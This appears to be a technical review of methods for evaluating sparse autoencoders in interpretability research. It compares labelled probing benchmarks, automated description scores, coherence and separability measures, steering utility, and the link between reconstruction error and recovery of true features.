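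Increasing SAE width also improved some metrics and worsened others. As width rose from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretation generally improved. Absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, and SCR fell in most of them. SAEs from another collection, Gemma Scope, showed the same pattern at widths of up to a million. The decline in SCR mostly persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, so it does not seem to be fully explained by a fixed number being a smaller share of a wider SAE. They suspect that wider SAEs split concepts into so many latents that removing a few no longer removes the concept.

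Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, report a similar conflict in image models. They matched groups of latents to human-labelled attributes, then made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. If the match is right, changing the belly from plain to striped should turn on the "striped" latents and turn off the "plain" ones. Wider SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes. A wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from, and some may match a label only by coincidence. Moderate widths gave the best balance between matching the labels and responding to the changes.

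No single L0 suits every test either. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, but results on RAVEL and TPP were better above 400. The researchers suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one latent, which makes them harder to change separately. SCR uses nearly the same procedure as TPP, but its results were not better at such high values.

ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best on one-latent probing, even though ReLU was the worst design on most other tests. This may be because latents in dense codes miss fewer examples. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 fired on more of the correct tokens but also on more of the wrong ones. Averaging over a whole text might make those false positives less harmful, since a latent can fire on many unrelated tokens and still have a higher average on texts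 with the right label. Such a latent would be useful to a classifier but hard for a person to interpret.

Training problems that have little to do with an SAE's design can also change its scores. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, the ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

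### How few concepts have labels

The 35 probing tasks can test at most 35 latents at k = 1, or about 0.05 percent of an SAE with 65,000 latents. The absorption test covers only first letters, and SCR and TPP use two datasets each. An SAE could do well on all these tests and still represent most other concepts badly. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect people's guesses about what a model represents, and the model may organise the same information differently.

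We can still use labelled tests to compare SAEs if the labelled concepts are reasonably typical. That assumption is more convincing for a general mechanism such as absorption, which should affect any specific concept that implies a broader one, than for a small difference in accuracy on news topics. However, first letters are unusual concepts, so the amount of absorption could be quite different for a pair such as "pig" and "mammal" than for first letters.

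The labels can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues checked a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical against a majority vote of three language models. The vote disagreed with the label for 25 percent of 1,000 sampled sentences. One latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 on the original labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, it matched the vote more often than a logistic regression classifier trained on the original labels. Wrong labels can therefore cause a latent's correct responses to be counted as errors, although over the whole set, the latent and the classifier were about equally accurate.

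### Why probing scores separate SAEs poorly

Karvonen and colleagues found that k-sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and L0 values. All the SAEs clearly beat the 0.65 accuracy of a baseline that used single coordinates of the residual stream. The test therefore distinguishes SAEs from these coordinates more easily than it distinguishes one SAE from another. Gao and colleagues had also found their probing score noisy, even with 61 datasets.

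Using more datasets has limited benefit. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs, released between October 2023 and December 2024, on 113 tasks, using SAEs with 16,000 latents from SAEBench. For each design, they chose the L0 with the best average result and used 16 latents per task. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and results varied far more between tasks than between designs. The 113 tasks later became part of SAEBench, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) rates this version as the most reliable of the tests it examines.

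Close scores can still help rule out harm. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same tasks to check a method designed to find dictionaries that are more consistent across training runs. With one or five latents, the method scored close to the strongest SAEs, so the gain in consistency did not seem to make concepts harder to locate. This argument depends on a good score requiring learned latents, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar one-latent accuracy for SAEs with some parts left random.

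### Ordinary probes do better than SAE probes

To detect a known concept, a researcher can train a classifier on the original activations and skip the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this approach with SAE probes on their 113 tasks, using Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents. The classifiers without an SAE were logistic regression and four other standard methods.

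The main comparison simulates a realistic choice in which a researcher has several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. If SAE probes are worth having, adding them to the options should improve the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

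Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a latent that already represents a concept leaves less to learn from examples. But SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average when training sets were as small as two examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. Plain logistic regression did better when some of the training labels were flipped, and on most of the eight tasks in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. For instance, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of nearly 1 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

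Some other studies had found an advantage for SAE probes, often when the probes combined activations from the whole text. In a test on 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage could depend on the baseline. Against ordinary probes that used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets when they also used the last token, and on 19.6 percent when they used the highest activation from any token. The second figure fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that the studies also differ in their classifiers and choice of latents, so their results need not contradict each other.

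These findings are strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers for known concepts, but much weaker evidence about which SAE is best. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.95 on a task, the best latent in one SAE scores 0.85, and the best latent in another scores 0.80. The first SAE isolates the concept better than the second, even though both score below logistic regression. The logistic regression score is the same whichever SAE is tested, so using it as a baseline cannot change how the SAEs rank on that task.

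The ordinary probe also has an easier task, because its training can use the labels to choose any direction in the activation space, whereas the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone supplied labels. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the paper's tests for the same property. So the activations contained the information, but the SAE had not isolated it in one latent, which is useful to know when comparing SAEs.

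Kantamneni and colleagues also warn that even a perfect set of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. Performing worse than logistic regression therefore does not show that an SAE's latents are wrong.

The results weaken the claim that labelled tests measure what users want. Someone who wants a classifier for a known concept should usually train one directly. Karvonen and colleagues accept that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tests, and describe probing and absorption as diagnostic. *Position* argues that the real strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model. Because those concepts have no labels in advance, labelled tests are also stand-ins for this use, and using them assumes that an SAE that isolates known concepts well will do the same for unknown ones.

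## The case for judging latents by their descriptions

Labelled tests cover only the concepts someone has already listed, but a researcher can try to describe any latent. Supporters of this approach argue that it is the most direct measure of what people want from an SAE. If a latent stands for one understandable concept, a reader should be able to predict from a short description when it fires on new text. If the predictions fail, either the description is poor or the latent has no simple meaning.

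Nobody can write and test descriptions for millions of latents by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. As van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tests that intervene on the model do not currently scale to that many latents.

### Writing and testing a description

Details vary between studies, but van der Ben and colleagues use a typical procedure:

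1. Run a corpus through the model and the SAE, and collect ten short passages on which the latent fires strongly.
2. Show them to a language model, the explainer, and ask it to describe the common pattern in one or two sentences.
3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, and ask it to predict the latent's behaviour on a set of passages without seeing the activations.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.

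In the "detection" version of step 3, the scorer reads 20 passages, ten of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. If it correctly labels seven of the active passages and nine of the inactive ones, its accuracy is 16/20, or 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In "fuzzing", the scorer judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In "simulation", it predicts the strength of the activation, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. "Purity" measures whether the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that express the described concept.

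A description's score depends heavily on the choice of test passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so the description "Socrates" would get a perfect score, as would any other description that led the scorer to predict no activation. Testing on the strongest activations avoids this problem, but if the latent fires more strongly on Socrates, Los Angeles may never appear in the examples or the test.

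Zhang and Wang propose DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) as an alternative. In each question, the scorer orders three passages by activation, with one low, one medium and one high. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, so guessing gives about 17 percent. Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 synthetic latents by comparing the correct description of each with one that swapped medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The test favors DAME, since the swap does not change whether the latent fires.

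### Activation coherence

Another way to avoid labels is to check whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. Pach and colleagues average the similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the images activate the latent. A separate image model supplies the similarities, so the score depends on that model. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3. Latents therefore tend to look more coherent when CLIP supplies the similarities.

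Filus and Pokuciński instead compare images by the SAE latents they activate. If $B_i$ is the set of latents active on image i, and $A_k$ is the set of images that activate latent k, the coherence of latent k is

$$s_k = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j \in A_k}\left[\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}\right]$$

A latent counts as active on an image if its value exceeds its average on the training data. Suppose a "wings" latent is active on two pictures. One also activates "beak", "feathers" and "sky", and the other "beak", "feathers" and "branch". The pictures share three of the five latents active on at least one of them, so the score is 0.6. If a latent is active on pictures of an island and a guitar, and each picture has four active latents but they share only that one, the score is 1/7, or 0.14.

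Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on 54 SAEs, 18 for each of three image models, by deleting concepts. They trained a linear probe to recognise 100 classes from the latents, set the latents with the largest weights for one class to zero, and measured how much accuracy the probe lost on that class. The probe lost more accuracy on SAEs with higher average coherence. When they deleted one latent, the correlation was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. Pach and colleagues' score did slightly better on DINOv3 and BLIP2 but worse on CLIP. For CLIP, neither score was clearly related to the loss of accuracy when the researchers deleted 16 or more latents.

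Sparsity may explain much of this result. TopK SAEs with ten active latents had the highest coherence, and deleting one of ten active latents should usually do more damage than deleting one of 64. The test also measures only the damage to the target class, not to other classes.

The formula favours sparse codes. Every pair of images in $A_k$ shares latent k, so the score cannot fall below 1/19 (about 0.05) with ten active latents per image, or about 0.008 with 64. An SAE with one active latent per image would get a perfect score whatever its latents meant. These minimums matter because actual scores can be low. One SAE that Filus and Pokuciński examined closely had an average score of 0.084.

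Among the TopK SAEs, higher coherence also came with worse reconstruction. On CLIP, those with ten active latents explained about 70 percent of the variance, and those with 64 explained about 90 percent. Choosing by coherence would therefore favour SAEs with less accurate reconstructions, much as choosing by the number of concept neurons did.

Coherence also puts general concepts at a disadvantage. A latent for "striped" might fire on zebras, shirts and road crossings, which have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that the score relies on concepts appearing in consistent contexts. They suggest also checking how much the original model's activations vary across the images that activate a latent.

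### Separating the activations of different concepts

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that uses labelled concepts instead of descriptions. It measures how much a latent's activation differs between concepts. For example, a latent that fires weakly on sports news and strongly on business news responds to both, but the strength of its activation still distinguishes them.

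Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the latent's activation on concept i, and let M be the average of the distributions for all k concepts. With H as entropy in bits, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

D is 0 if the latent behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For example, if an on-off latent fires on 90 percent of sports stories and 10 percent of business stories, H(M) is 1 and each $f_i$ has an entropy of 0.47, so D is about 0.73. An SAE's separability score is the average of D over its latents.

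On news topics, the score was 0.37 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 0.65 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with 65,000. The order was the same on the other four datasets. Part of the gap may arise because a latent scores 1 if it fires for only one concept, even if it fires just once in the whole dataset. A wide, sparse SAE is likely to have more latents that fire this rarely.

Fereidouni and colleagues then removed concepts by weakening the activations associated with them. As in SAEBench's TPP test, they subtracted the average loss of accuracy on other concepts from the loss on the target. The result had a correlation of 0.77 with separability, but this figure pools SAEs with ordinary neurons, so it may mostly reflect the difference between SAEs and neurons. Comparing the two SAEs is more relevant to choosing an SAE. The wider one, which had the higher separability, allowed more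 selective removal on four of the five datasets with Fereidouni and colleagues' own removal method.

### How much depends on the procedure

A description score is useful for comparing SAEs only if it depends more on the SAE than on the details of the test. Van der Ben and colleagues examined this with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using roughly 250 latents for most comparisons. They varied the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer and the wording of the description, and compared three SAE designs for each model. The table gives each factor's percentage share of the variance in scores, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

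| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four test choices together affected every score more than SAE design did. For one latent, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same procedure.

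Design could still matter despite these shares, because each model had only three SAEs, which may have been about equally interpretable. Some variation between corpora could also be real, since a latent for programming code may have no clear role in an encyclopedia. But scores also varied between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

The simulation scores vary by a suspicious amount between draws. On Pythia, the average over about 240 latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five draws. If each latent's examples varied independently, these averages should differ by only a few hundredths, so something that affected many latents at once must have changed between draws. The printed prompt also calls for one prediction per passage, although the paper defines simulation as predicting the activation on every token.

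Detection scores varied much less, with averages between 0.611 and 0.629 across the same draws. SAEBench uses a test of this kind and applies the same procedure to every SAE, so differences between papers do not affect its rankings. This criticism therefore applies less to its finding that wider SAEs generally have better description scores.

Scores for individual latents are less reliable, even with detection. The ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The small number of test passages probably contributes. With ten active and ten inactive passages, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.05, about as much as latents typically differed within a draw. Using more passages should help, but scoring them would take more compute.

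Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws and reporting how consistent the scores are. They want researchers to keep using automated interpretation, but more carefully.

### Mixed and redundant latents behind good averages

An average score counts every latent equally, but some latents contribute much more to the code than others. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance, the share of the total activation on an input that comes from one latent:

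$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

Even when the average is good, the most dominant latents may be unclear, which would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the SAE to explain the model's behaviour.

Zhang and Wang argue more broadly that researchers should evaluate the dictionary as a set of "atomic interpretable units", the basic parts of an explanation. They derive five requirements. Each latent should represent one concept, and each concept should have one latent. The dictionary should also cover all the relevant concepts, contain no dead latents and activate only a few latents per input. A description score tests only the first requirement, one latent at a time.

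Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, sampling over 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8 percent on average, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. Dominant latents scored lower in 65 percent of SAEs, and the gap persisted with longer descriptions and in comparisons of latents that fired equally often. It was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5 to 6 percentage points. The difference was not significant for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, possibly because these had a high L0.

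Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Descriptions can miss this redundancy because they cover when a latent fires, not what it adds to the reconstruction. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, so accurate descriptions would make them look unrelated. But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this pattern "feature sharding".

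The overall difference in DAME scores is only 2.3 percentage points, and both groups did far better than chance. Ranking activations is also a demanding test of whether a latent has one meaning. A latent could respond only to French text and still vary in strength for reasons that a short description doesn't mention. The example of "the" and "whose" is also open to interpretation, because both words usually come before a noun, so two separate latents could reasonably have a similar effect on the next word.

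These results support improving description scores more than dropping them. Researchers could report scores for dominant latents separately and compare decoder directions to find duplicates, neither of which requires labels.

### Whether latents with better descriptions steer better

Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to bring its concept into the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better description scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of L0, each with about 16,000 latents.

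They measured interpretability with SAEBench's description test. For steering, they took 100 described latents from each SAE and tried six strengths, choosing the best strength on five instructions and testing it on five others. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and remained fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

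$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a latent that forces its concept into the text but ruins the grammar gets no credit.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both and −1 if every pair is reversed. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30, so roughly 65 percent of pairs were in the same order. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. It weakened as L0 rose, and at an L0 of about 520, τ was −0.22, which was not clearly different from zero.

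They then selected latents that had a large effect on the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. Their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, so description scores no longer helped predict which SAE would steer best.

This result does not show that clear latents steer badly. Even after selecting latents, Wang and colleagues used the interpretability score of the whole SAE rather than that of the selected latents. They also kept whichever group of latents steered best in each SAE. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether, among latents with strong effects, those with better descriptions steer better or worse.

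There is also no strong reason to expect the two scores to agree, because descriptions do not cover a latent's effect on the output. Someone who wants to detect a concept or read an explanation of the model's behaviour may not need a latent that steers well. Wang and colleagues expect descriptions to remain useful for tasks such as filtering data, but for steering they recommend choosing latents by their effect on the model.

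## Whether better reconstruction means truer concepts

An SAE can sometimes reconstruct its inputs better with the wrong decoder directions than with the right ones. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third of inputs contain only the first feature, a third only the second, and a third both. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input.

If the decoder directions are the true features, the SAE reconstructs (1, 0) and (0, 1) perfectly. For (1, 1) it can supply only one of the two features, which leaves a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error over the three inputs is 1/3.

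Now tilt each decoder direction towards the other by an angle θ, which gives (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The smallest squared error with one direction of length one is the squared length of the input minus its squared inner product with that direction. For (1, 0), this is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ, and the result for (0, 1) is the same. For (1, 1), it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², or 1 − sin 2θ. The mean error is

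$$E(\theta) = \frac{2\sin^2\theta + 1 - \sin 2\theta}{3} = \frac{2 - \cos 2\theta - \sin 2\theta}{3}$$

This is lowest when sin 2θ equals cos 2θ, at θ = 22.5°.

| Input | Error with true directions | Error with directions tilted by 22.5° |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.146 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.146 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.293 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.195 |

Both dictionaries have an L0 of 1, so a researcher comparing them at equal sparsity would choose the tilted one. But its latents no longer represent single features. It reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.85, 0.35), which includes part of a feature absent from the input.

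The problem comes from the limit on active latents. If the SAE may activate two latents, the true dictionary has no error. The tilted dictionary still cannot reconstruct (1, 0), because removing the unwanted part would require a negative activation. Its lowest possible mean error is 0.098.

The size of the tilt depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs alone with probability p and both occur together with probability q, the best angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = q/p. Two independent features that each occur in 10 percent of inputs would tilt by about 3 degrees.

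### Trained SAEs with too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their synthetic data had 50 perpendicular features with random correlations between them, and 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

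They then limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5 as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. The trained SAE also had lower error at other L0 values below 11, so a researcher choosing by the sparsity-reconstruction frontier would reject the SAE with the right features.

Even an L0 that is slightly too low can cause latents to mix features. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and the latents for those four came to include part of that feature. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the latents included a negative part of it instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a little of "not Harry Potter" because the two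 topics rarely occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general result about TopK SAEs with one latent per feature. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE has active latents, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error. Tilting one latent by a small amount ε towards another feature reduces the error in proportion to ε on inputs where the SAE has to leave that feature out, and increases it only in proportion to ε² on other inputs. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error.

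The theorem shows that training will push the SAE away from the correct dictionary, but not how far. It also assumes perpendicular features and an SAE without biases, and it predicts only positive mixing. The experiments found negative mixing for negatively correlated features and none for uncorrelated ones. The decoder bias in the trained SAEs probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent only has to correct for deviations from that average.

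The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. The SAE found the correct features when the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11, but many latents remained wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

### Checking L0 with decoder similarity

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. If many latents take on part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. In the two-feature example, the tilt raises the cosine similarity of the two directions from 0 to 0.71. For an SAE with h latents, the researchers average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

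$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

A researcher trains SAEs with several L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{dec}$. On the synthetic data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to the true L0 when the 50 features had only 40 dimensions and so could not all be perpendicular. JumpReLU SAEs also had their minimum at the true L0, and their L0 settled near 11 for a wide range of penalty weights.

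The check is less precise on language models. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{dec}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The check also requires training many SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single training run, but this needed a lot of tuning in language models.

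A low $c_{dec}$ does not establish that the latents are right, either. Rotating all 50 correct directions together would keep them perpendicular, so $c_{dec}$ would still be 0, but the latents would now mix features. And if a model stores related concepts, such as "dog" and "wolf", in similar directions, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest $c_{dec}$. The measure is therefore more useful for choosing the L0 of one SAE design than for judging whether a dictionary is correct.

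### Evidence from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested them on the probing tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. On layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, and $c_{dec}$ rose sharply below that. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimate the right L0 to be between 200 and 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

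One measure uses labelled text and the other uses only the decoder, so their agreement is good evidence that a very low L0 harms these SAEs. It is weaker evidence that about 200 features are really active. The differences in probing were modest, with F1 scores on layer 12 of roughly 0.78 to 0.84. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, so how much a too-high L0 hurts depends on the SAE design.

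### Accurate reconstruction from dense codes

A high L0 makes reconstruction easier, which makes a low error weaker evidence that the directions are right. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features. Even in the best of the ten settings, only 3.6 percent of features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The median similarity between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73.

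The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true codes. In every setting, an average of at least 75 latents were active, more than the input's 64 dimensions. With that many active latents, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same input accurately. The count includes activations as small as 10⁻⁸, so it may overstate how many latents contributed much.

Neither a stronger penalty nor more training solved the problem. The SAEs matched the true features best at the second-strongest of five penalties, and their code became denser again at the strongest. Doubling the training of the best SAEs raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. These SAEs used the original design without later improvements, and Plascencia does not claim that recovery is impossible.

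*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a case in which stronger sparsity helped a great deal. It uses a small network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. The table gives the results for SAEs with an L1 penalty. A feature counts as recovered if a latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

| Penalty weight | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
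|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

Here the SAE with the worst reconstruction has the best features. This is consistent with the finding that too low an L0 causes mixing, because all four SAEs have an L0 above the true value. Each feature is present 5 percent of the time, so only about one of the 22 is active on average, and lowering L0 brings the SAEs closer to that number.

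A TopK SAE with an L0 of about 4 recovered all 22 features. At an L0 of 9 to 13, TopK had roughly a tenth of the L1 design's reconstruction error, but its feature recovery declined similarly. So even between designs with the same L0, reconstruction is not a reliable guide to feature recovery if that L0 is far too high.

### How an SAE can miss most features

Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They made the most common features occur in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000, to imitate the uneven frequencies in real models.

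TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Reconstruction barely reveals the failure because the features occur at uneven frequencies. The most common 8 percent account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, while the rarer half, 1,600 features, account for less than 1 percent. An SAE could miss that entire half with almost no effect on explained variance, which would be a serious problem for a researcher looking for a rare concept.

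Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Those three designs still explained about 67 percent of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK does better because its fixed limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

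TopK's success is compatible with the theorem about mixing, because the tilt towards any one feature should be tiny. More than 40 percent of these inputs contain more than 20 features, but each feature occurs in only 0.6 percent of inputs and independently of the others, so any particular pair very rarely occurs together.

The recovery rates are not estimates for language models. The synthetic features are independent, which should make them easier to separate, but they are also more crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. Gemma 2 2B would have about one for every 12 if 200 features were active in its 2,304 dimensions. TopK's advantage may not carry over either, since TopK SAEs with some parts left random remained competitive with fully trained ones on Gemma's activations.

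### When reconstruction does rank SAEs correctly

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on data from *SynthSAEBench*, whose features have a more realistic pattern of correlations. They measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over all features.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
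|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They present these results as further evidence that an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the right features. The individual scores support this, since BatchTopK explained 89 percent of the variance at k = 100 with a recovery of only 0.489. But explained variance and recovery rank the SAEs almost identically, and the same design scores best on both. At k = 20 the order is the same, and at k = 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK change places, with nearly equal scores on both measures.

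Theory also gives reasons to expect reconstruction to help under the right conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers inputs that a sparse dictionary can describe exactly. It assumes, among other things, that no small group of directions nearly cancels out, so the code can be recovered from the activation. Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active latents than the true one, and any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total than the true one must have at least twice as many active at once.

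The guarantee applies only if the reconstruction is both exact and sparse. Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost exactly but were far too dense, while Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had the right L0 but left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. SAEs for language models also leave some error, so the theorem supports using reconstruction at a suitable L0 but doesn't guarantee that the best available SAE has the right features.

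### Error within a concept

Explained variance can also be high when an SAE represents only the average example of each concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a cluster of activations and divides the SAE's squared error on the cluster by the variance within it, which gives the FVU within one concept. An SAE that outputs the center of the cluster for every example scores exactly 1. A score below 1 means that the SAE also explains some of the differences between examples. A score of exactly 1 suggests that the SAE outputs only the center but doesn't prove it, since other errors could happen to have the same size.

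Suppose two equally common concepts have centers 10 units apart, and each has a variance of 1 around its center. The total variance is 5² + 1 = 26. An SAE that outputs only the two centers has an FVU of 1/26, or about 0.04, although it captures none of the variation within either concept.

One latent for each cluster would separate the two concepts perfectly, which may be all a researcher needs. Reducing the error further would require information about variation within the clusters. The extra latents that encode this variation might represent meaningful subtypes, but they could also be arbitrary axes.

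Hindupur and colleagues observed such arbitrary axes in an experiment with six clusters in two dimensions. With dense codes, TopK clearly had the lowest error because it used two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. Those latents could reconstruct any point, but neither corresponded to a cluster.

The other designs had similar errors but differed in how well their latents matched the clusters. The best latents of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster far from the origin, but at most about 0.5 for a closer one that no flat boundary could separate from the rest. The researchers' own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to their distance from the input and reached an F1 of 1 for both clusters.

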